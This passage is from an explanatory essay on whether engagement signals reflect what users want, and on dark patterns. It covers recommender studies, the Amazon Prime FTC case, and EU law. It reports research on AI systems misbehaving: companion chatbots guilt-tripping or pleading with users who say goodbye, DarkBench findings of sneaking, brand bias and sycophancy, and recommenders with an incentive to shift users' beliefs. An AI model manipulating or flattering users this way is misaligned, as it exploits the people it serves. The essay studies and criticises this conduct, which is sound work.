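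Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people watch what Netflix recommends. They compared users who were recommended a title with average users who weren't. About 51% of the difference in viewing arose because the first group was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% arose because Netflix picked people on whom the recommendation had an unusually large effect, and only 7% came from the boost a recommendation would give anyone. Netflix evidently knows a great deal about who will respond to which recommendations.

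However, the outcome in this model is whether someone watched a title for a set number of minutes. This measures choice, and the researchers decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit. They note that engagement is correlated with customers keeping their subscriptions, which should partly reflect a benefit. Paying every month is probably better evidence of satisfaction than pressing play, though people also keep subscriptions out of habit.

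### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party to show how a well-meaning host can make a guest worse off. The guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that he loves chips and refills it. The guest finishes the second bowl too, then goes home wishing he had eaten fewer. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the host can't tell from an empty bowl whether the guest will be glad of a refill or regret it.

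Their model gives each user two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. A deliberate self looks ahead and decides whether a visit is worth the time. Kleinberg and colleagues count the deliberate self's preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities:

- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
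- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. During the first, the deliberate self wants to be there. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of $\bar{v} - W$. In the second phase she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs her $W$. Her expected session length $T$ and expected benefit $S$ are therefore

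$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $E[S]$ would be negative, the deliberate self foresees this and she does not open the app at all.

For illustration, let $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$. She wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. Now suppose the platform makes its content steadily more moreish and changes nothing else.

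| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

The platform can observe the middle column but not the last one, so every change looks like an improvement until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

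The platform could also have lengthened her sessions by offering content that held her real interest for longer. If $q$ rose to about 0.93 and $p$ stayed at zero, she would again look at 14 items per session, but her benefit would be 7 instead of 1. The platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

In practice, gripping content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose the value of each item rises with moreishness, so that $\bar{v} = 1.5 + 0.5p$. Her benefit now rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at $p = 0.55$, where sessions last 11 items. Up to that point, higher engagement indicates that she benefits more. A platform that pursued longer sessions would keep raising $p$ to 0.90, where she would look at nearly 20 items per visit and gain nothing.

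The platform in this model tries only to benefit its users, but it misreads their behaviour. Many critics of social media blame advertising, which pays companies to hold people's attention, but changing how this platform makes money would not solve the problem. A browser plug-in that re-ranked a user's feed using only her past activity would misread her behaviour in the same way.

The model shows that engagement can be a poor measure of benefit, but not how often it is. For some content, engagement works well. In a poster on the model, Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one. They assume that the deliberate self is right, but someone who enjoyed an idle evening may not agree that it was a loss. And because the deliberate self correctly predicts the average visit, no user in the model keeps returning to an app that makes her worse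 off overall. Some real users may well do so, in which case the model understates the harm platforms do.

### What users say about their own feeds

Researchers cannot observe a deliberate self, but they can ask people whether they want to see the posts an algorithm picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

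The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the newest-first feed in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| User wants posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| User wants posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
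| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose, which gives some support to revealed preference. But although Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a newest-first feed, users preferred the political posts in the newest-first feed.

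Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so posts by how much the person had said they wanted them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, and it made readers happier. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore suit each of them but harm public debate. The result could change with a larger choice of posts, since half of this small pool came from the engagement ranking. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

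A later audit suggests that some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence of what people want than others. Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, asked about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, and compared the answers with the values a language model identified in posts. Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these tended to conflict with their values, with a correlation of −0.15. This second correlation was clearly negative for Democrats but close to zero for Republicans, and it became slightly positive for Republicans when the researchers repeated the study.

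They then looked at what participants did over the next 24 hours.

| Action | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People probably reply to some posts because they object to them. If the algorithm treats each reply as a strong sign that the user wants similar posts, it will keep showing them posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on individual behaviour are limited to 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, the problem is more the choice of which behaviour to learn from than learning from behaviour itself. Following an account is also behaviour, so a defender of revealed preference could keep the principle and give the most weight to people's most deliberate actions.

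However, deliberate actions can have other purposes. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people would see. A user who likes a post to help a little-known author may not want to see more posts like it.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) looked at how 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 explained such conflicts. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as usual. Each then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to what they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to those from low-quality ones,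 but didn't engage with them any more. One participant recalled liking a single post about a conspiracy theory and then being shown many more like it.

In interviews, the participants built a news feed from 15 posts for an imagined young activist, conservative or undecided voter. They found the feeds they built more satisfying than one that ranked the posts by engagement, and their feeds favoured more trustworthy sources. Unlike the re-ranked feeds in Milli's study, theirs contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed. That may be because they were choosing for an imaginary person, and a balanced mix is easier to choose for someone else than for oneself.

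The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded four people who didn't have one. The engagement feed was also a weak baseline, because it ranked posts by total engagement without considering the reader's tastes, which real platforms work hard to predict.

### Why not just ask?

Many platforms already ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven content platforms agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and include that prediction in the post's score, and that this can help to keep users. But because few users answer surveys and all of them produce clicks, survey answers are harder to predict, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

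People also may not know what they want, or at least not why they want it. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine pairs of emails and say which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Each person made 15 choices, for 750 in all.

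Effort had the strongest influence. Its correlation with how often people wanted help was 0.60, while urgency's was about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first. Two-thirds of them mentioned urgency when they looked back on their choices, though it had appeared in only a fifth of the reasons they gave while choosing.

Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices from the four factors. They got 57.7% right with weights taken from people's own rankings, slightly more (58.9%) with equal weights, and 61.3% with weights taken from people's choices. They conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of surveys.

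That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Urgency came first only narrowly, with an average rank of 2.06 against 2.18 for effort, and the best method was less than four percentage points more accurate than the worst. Accuracy was also measured by how well each method predicted people's choices, so it doesn't show whether the choices or the rankings were a better guide to which help would have benefited them. What the researchers call behaviour was a set of answers to questions about imaginary cases, and nobody in the study wrote an email. The study is a good reason not to ask people for general rules about when they want help, but it doesn't count against asking them about particular cases, as Milli and colleagues did with posts.

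Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, would have the system estimate the benefit itself. They imagine someone who follows a recommendation to a popular restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and ends up wishing she had gone to a nearby café. Their system would subtract the cost of the journey from her expected enjoyment to get her net benefit $U$. It would recommend the restaurant only if

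$$\Pr(U \geq 0) \geq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is how sure it has to be that she won't end up worse off. If no option passes, the system suggests nothing and lets her choose for herself. Horvitz's rule for when to act works in a similar way, and it has the same weakness, that someone has to supply the utilities. Uğurel and Yabe have tested the idea only on simulated travellers, whose enjoyment they could calculate because they had programmed it. With real people, the system would have to estimate enjoyment from visits, ratings or surveys, all of which can mislead.

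### When the system changes its user

Clicks and surveys are both supposed to measure preferences people already have. But a recommender also influences what people do, and then learns from that behavior.

In spring 2022, the video platform that Luo and colleagues studied ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly messages, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. Each user's bonus ended once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

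Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the users with the bonus spent 14.75% *more* time on the app at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some users very little celebrity content, so it lacked the data to predict whether they liked it. The campaign forced it to show them more. When people watched, their responses provided new data, which changed what the system showed them after the bonus ended. Over the following eight weeks, games took up 3.9% more of their recommendations than they would have otherwise, and books 2.4% less. Categories associated with celebrity videos generally gained the most. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the recommender did not control, did not change.

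These patterns fit the explanation well, but they are indirect evidence, and Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform in general. The effect is also surprisingly large for one short video. Only 18% of the users with the bonus received a reminder, and for people who saw one because of the bonus, the estimated increase in night-time use is 93%.

Luo and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the system had underestimated what these users wanted, and that the campaign corrected this by improving the match between people and videos. But their evidence for a better match is that people watched more, and nobody asked the users whether they were glad to be up watching. A user who watches gaming clips at three in the morning, after a pianist has told her to go to sleep, might say that the recommendations appeal to a weakness. The researchers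 acknowledge that the effect on users' welfare is an open question. The new feed may also have created some of the demand that it seemed to reveal.

An experiment on writing gives clearer evidence that software can change people's views, because the researchers measured opinions as well as use. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad. The suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

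The survey result suggests that asking people directly may not solve the problem of misleading behaviour. If an assistant has nudged a user towards a view, both her writing and her answers may confirm that the suggestions suited her. The hidden experts in Microsoft's Excel study similarly misled themselves when people followed their wrong advice. The survey came straight after the writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted.

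Simpler judgments can shift too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Participants had heard that the AI had been trained for the task, so deferring to it could be sensible, but they also became more biased themselves.

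### Which self should count?

If a system can change what people want, "give people what they want" is no longer a complete instruction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier instructions or her current ones.

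Now suppose its designers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. It might learn that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She would then eat fast food without guilt and be truly satisfied, but the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decision-making over time. In the standard version, a system in state $s$ takes an action $a$, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. Their version adds the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Her state of mind determines how she rates what happens, and the system's actions can change it. Over $H$ steps, the total reward is

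$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A designer has to decide whose $\theta$ goes into this formula: hers at the start, at the end, at each moment, or some other.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. He would rate the first showing at −100 and, once he believes, each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person can change in only one direction. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the original person ever could, a system that adds up ratings in this way will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

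Neither short-term nor long-term planning is safe in every case. A system that never plans ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would choose clickbait, which gets clicks now and later makes users stop trusting the recommendations. YouTube explored longer planning partly for that reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find a flaw in each.

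| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves of it afterwards |
| The person at the start | She can't outgrow her old preferences |
| The person she would have become without the system | The system can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
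| The person at each moment, with a ban on influencing her | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at the next step only | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |
| Every version she could become, with each preferring the system's actions to doing nothing | They may agree on nothing, so the system does nothing |

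Recommenders that maximise total engagement come closest to the first row, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. According to Carroll and colleagues' argument, such a recommender can have an incentive to change its users even if no one at the company intends this.

A system that serves only the original person, as in the third row, has no incentive to win over a later one, but it can still fail to protect the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves that ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he comes to hate it.

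Most people would say that Bob's original judgment should count, because the conspiracy theories corrupted him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe welcome influence. Suppose Bob hates his first month of piano practice and then comes to love the piano. The numbers could be identical, but here his later judgment seems better. So even a perfect forecast of how Bob would feel under each course of action would not be enough to determine what the system should do.

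The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a system to influence someone only when every version of her would be at least as happy with the result as if the system had done nothing. This permits some teaching or therapy, where the purpose is to change a person, but no influence in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

The proposal also requires a designer to know what would have happened to the person without the system. Milli and colleagues used the newest posts from followed accounts as their baseline, but they note that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them. The algorithm has therefore partly shaped the baseline feed of a user who has been on the platform for some years.

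## When is knowledge of users turned against them?

The platform in Kleinberg's model means well but misunderstands its users. A company can also understand its users well and use what it learns to get more money, data or time out of them. In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull coined the term *dark patterns* for interface designs that steer users into choices against their interests or intentions. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) define them in *Dark Patterns at Scale* as designs that benefit the service by getting people to make decisions they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose an alternative. With such a design, the company profits by widening the gap between what a person chooses, $D$, and what she would choose on reflection, $D^*$.

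### Four designs and what they exploit

Many people keep the option a company has set for them, so a shop that ticks the box for a monthly plan in advance will sell the plan to some customers who wouldn't have ticked it themselves. This *preselected default* works on people who don't notice the box and on people who assume the standard setting is the sensible one.

*Obstructed cancellation* exploits users' limited time and patience. A subscriber may have to find the right page, turn down three offers and confirm twice. Each step is a small nuisance, but at any of them she may put off the rest until tomorrow and keep paying in the meantime.

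People also tend to value things more when they are scarce, so companies invent deadlines. Mathur and colleagues give the example of a discount that seems about to expire but restarts whenever the user refreshes the page. This *false urgency* also discourages users from comparing prices elsewhere.

With *nagging*, a company keeps making the same request, for instance to turn on notifications. The user has to refuse every time, because a single yes turns them on. Suppose she is 95% likely to refuse each request and her answers are independent. The chance that she has given in by the twentieth request is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If she gives in, a company that looks only at her final setting would conclude that she wanted notifications.

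Ordinary persuasion, such as showing several photos of a product or offering to take returns, may encourage people to buy but doesn't subvert their decisions, so Mathur and colleagues don't count it as a dark pattern. A notice that two seats are left is useful if it is true. Even a default can save people trouble if most of them would pick it after reading the small print.

Honest mistakes are harder to tell apart from dark patterns. Designers sometimes change users' behaviour in ways they did not intend, as the Chinese video platform did when its bedtime messages kept people up. Some researchers call designs with such side effects "antipatterns". In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) reserve the term "dark pattern" for cases in which designers *knowingly* confuse or manipulate users. But an outsider usually can't tell from a confusing page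 what its designers knew. A company's response after it learns that a page misleads people is more revealing.

### How common they are and how well they work

Mathur and colleagues built a program that visited about 11,000 popular shopping sites, opened some 53,000 product pages, put products in the cart and went to the checkout. Software then grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those visited. More popular sites were more likely to have them. On 183 sites the designs were plainly deceptive.

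The true figure must be higher, because the program read only text and could not detect tricks that depend on colour or layout. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 240 popular mobile apps that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them.

The wide use of dark patterns suggests that they work but doesn't prove it, as Strahilevitz (2022) pointed out in a presentation to California's privacy regulator. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on large samples of American adults, weighted to resemble the country's online population. They told participants that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and the participants believed that their own money was at stake. The plan was fictitious and nobody paid anything, which the researchers explained at the end. The steps required to decline the plan differed between groups.

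Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people who faced mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely as the control group to stay enrolled in a plan, and people who faced aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the design caused the difference. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, and the design affected enrollment more than the plan's price did. This is a problem for anyone who treats purchases as revealed preferences, since a higher price should have put off more people if they had kept the plan because they wanted it.

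The mild designs also provoked less anger, according to the University of Chicago Law School. A company that cares about its reputation may therefore do better with mild designs, which are also harder for customers and regulators to notice.

### The Amazon Prime case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and online video and cost $14.99 a month at the time. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) reproduces the checkout pages in detail.

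Before she could pay, an Amazon customer had to go through a page offering a free trial of Prime, which turned into a paid subscription unless she cancelled. A large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled her in the trial, even if she then abandoned her shopping. To decline, she had to find a less conspicuous blue link, labelled in 2018 "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price was in small print at the bottom of the page.

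In another version of the checkout, Amazon listed several delivery options and preselected free same-day delivery, which came with a Prime trial. The page where the shopper chose how to pay did not mention Prime, although Amazon would later charge the same card for it. The order total on the last page also left out the price of Prime.

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, but cancelling meant getting through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, according to a complaint reported by Courthouse News. The "End Membership" button only started this process, which Amazon employees called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. According to Vice, internal documents obtained by Insider indicated that cancellations dropped by 14% after Amazon introduced it. A drop of that size could occur even if few people gave up at any one point. If one subscriber in forty gave up at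 each of the six clicks, about 14% would never finish cancelling.

The case goes beyond bad checkout design because Amazon allegedly knew that people were joining Prime by accident. In early 2019 it surveyed people who had cancelled Prime, and some answered that they had never meant to join (the percentage is redacted in the public complaint). In June that year, the FTC alleged, a senior executive told his staff not to deal with the problem unless they could do so without losing subscribers. A later memo rejected "clarifying" the sign-up process because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. In December 2020 executives reversed changes that would have prevented some of the accidental sign-ups. Some employees objected throughout, but Amazon judged the Prime department by its number of subscribers.

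If these allegations are accurate, Amazon checked whether its customers' choices matched their intentions, which few companies attempt, and found people for whom they did not. Knowing this did not lead it to treat them better, because their mistakes were profitable.

Amazon called the FTC's claims false, but settled in September 2025. The FTC announced a civil penalty of $1 billion and refunds of $1.5 billion for an estimated 35 million consumers, or about $43 each. The $2.5 billion total is about a tenth of the $25 billion a year that, according to the complaint, Amazon took in Prime fees. The settlement also required Amazon to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms during sign-up, let people cancel as easily as they had joined, and pay for an independent supervisor to monitor the refunds.

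Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as the law firm Willkie (2025) notes, and a spokesman told PBS that the company and its executives "have always followed the law". The allegations about what executives knew never reached a verdict.

### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot can steer people without any buttons or boxes. DarkBench, a test by Kran and colleagues, uses 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of unwanted behaviour. The researchers wrote some prompts by hand, had language models generate more in the same style, and tried them all on 14 models from five companies. Three of the tested models also judged the answers, and human experts reviewed samples.

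| Category | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Cultivating a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation, criminal advice and the like | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Giving the impression of being a person | 35% |
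| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The average across the categories was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues chose prompts that would provoke dark patterns, so these numbers don't measure how often they occur in a typical user's conversations. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are no guide to current ones. The researchers also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their products.

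Some of the categories also include behaviour that isn't a trick played on the user. A model that writes misinformation on request may be dangerous, but it is doing what its user asked. A summary can change the meaning of a text because the model is bad at summarising. Testing models' answers can't show what the models were designed to do, so it can't establish Kran and colleagues' claim that some are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Models from the same developer did get similar scores, which suggests that a company's training choices make a difference.

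Brand bias matters most for assistants that carry advertising or earn commission. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best chatbot can guess that its maker has an interest in the answer, but if she asks for a hotel, she can't know whether one of the hotels pays the company unless the company tells her. A takeaway app has the same conflict of interest when a restaurant pays it a higher commission, but the conflict is harder to see with a chatbot because she gets one fluent recommendation instead of a list. DarkBench doesn't test for this kind of bias. Kran and colleagues derived its categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions.

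Better evidence of harm comes from companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or romantic partners. Some users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the software a precise signal that they are about to go. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. For each app, they had the language model GPT-4o play the user 200 times, each time exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pleading or a hint of something the user would miss.

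| App | Carried adverts | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

Across the first five apps, the average was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Its clean record shows that a companion can simply say goodbye. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, since Chai carried adverts and had a lower rate than two apps without them. The first five apps all sold paid extras, though, so their makers had some reason to keep people talking.

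The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies wanted the chatbots to plead. A language model composes the replies, so no designer has to write "please don't leave". The model may have picked up such lines from romantic fiction, or from training that rewarded long conversations. This makes it hard to tell a dark pattern from an honest mistake, at least until the company has been told about the replies.

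De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and sent a goodbye message. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or a tactic copied from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
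|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, and anger explained many of the extra messages in the other groups. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one offered to talk again that evening after the chatbot refused to let them go. A company that measures engagement would count all of these messages as a success.

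The experiment may overstate the effect on people who urgently need to leave. The researchers decided when participants would say goodbye, so most participants probably had no such need.

### Accuracy and loyalty

A system's *accuracy* is how well it predicts its user, and its *loyalty* is whether it uses those predictions for her benefit, as she would judge it on reflection. In Horvitz's rule for when software should act, accuracy concerns the probability that the user has a goal, while loyalty concerns whose utilities are counted. A company can therefore improve a system's accuracy without changing its loyalty.

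A more accurate user model can even leave users worse off. Suppose a company runs a travel assistant and earns as commission whatever its users overpay for a hotel. Half of them will go elsewhere if they overpay by more than $10, and the other half if they overpay by more than $15. If the company can't tell the two groups apart, it earns the most by having everyone overpay by $10. At $15 it would lose half its users and earn an average of only $7.50 per original user. If its user model improves enough to distinguish the groups, it can take $10 from each user in the first and $15 from each user in the second, raising the average loss to $12.50. A loyal assistant would use the same model to find each person a hotel she liked at the lowest price.

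The real cases in this section arguably involve little understanding of users. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 firms that sold dark patterns as ready-made add-ons for shopping sites, and a countdown clock sold this way works without any information about the shopper. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion chatbot's "one more thing" message worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so its effect did not depend on the chatbot learning about the user. These designs rely on a few rough generalisations, such as that people keep defaults and dislike unanswered questions.

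That is a fair description of most of them, so they show that correct predictions about people don't guarantee good treatment, but leave open whether deep understanding would bring it. The four tests of understanding are more useful for that question. A fraudster can keep up with changes in his victim's life, know her reasons and notice when he is unsure of her. He fails only the last test, because she would not endorse what he does with this knowledge. A system that passed all four tests would treat its user well, but only because the fourth measures loyalty directly, and progress on the other three doesn't help a system pass it.

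Dark patterns may become more sophisticated. Netflix already picks out the viewers who respond most to a recommendation, and a company that can do that could also look for the customers who are worst at resisting a countdown clock. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that chatbots might use personal data to tailor emotional appeals, though their own experiments used the same messages for everyone.

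Competition might keep companies loyal to their users if users left the ones that manipulated them. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a goodbye exchange with a chatbot and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it pleaded. It was only 43 for "one more thing", the tactic that had kept people longest, even though participants rated that message as more manipulative than the neutral one. As with the mild designs in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, users seem less likely to leave over effective manipulation than over clumsy manipulation.

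### What European law covers

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this ban doesn't apply to traders that aren't platforms, or to practices that fall under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices and data protection.

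On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Its Article 10 would apply a similar ban to every trader with an online interface and add a list of designs that would always be illegal. These include false claims that a product has almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the proposal became law.

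The draft could also affect companion chatbots. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that EU rules on unfair practices protect. An app that pressured a user to keep chatting might therefore break the law even if the user spent no money. They consider it an open question how well the draft would protect consumers who deal with AI agents.

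The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the draft would ban personalised advertising only when it targets people whom the trader knows to be minors or uses specially protected data, such as health records. A delivery company could still learn from a woman's orders when she finds it hardest to say no and show her adverts at those times, unless a court decided that this was manipulation under Article 10.

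## Do AI assistants understand users or learn what pleases them?

A companion chatbot that begs its user to stay may have learned to do so in training, without anyone at the company wanting it. General assistants such as ChatGPT are also trained partly on people's approval. This training is usually suspected of causing *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

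### From paired answers to an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company then trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers.

Training on preferences comes next. In the standard version, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Once these raters have made many thousands of choices, the developer trains a second network, called a *reward model*, to give answers scores that fit the choices. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to request $x$, the reward model assumes that a rater will pick $a$ over $b$ with probability

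$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If they are equal, each answer wins half the time.

Suppose a user asks what the assistant thinks of her plan to leave her job and open a café. One answer calls the plan brave and inspiring, while the other points out that her budget leaves out the rent. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, its advantage in reward is

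$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. An assistant that chased the score without limit could end up writing nonsense that the reward model happens to like, so the developer subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. Let $\pi_0$ stand for the original model's probability of giving an answer, $\pi^*$ for the fully optimised assistant's, and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. The best balance between reward and penalty is then

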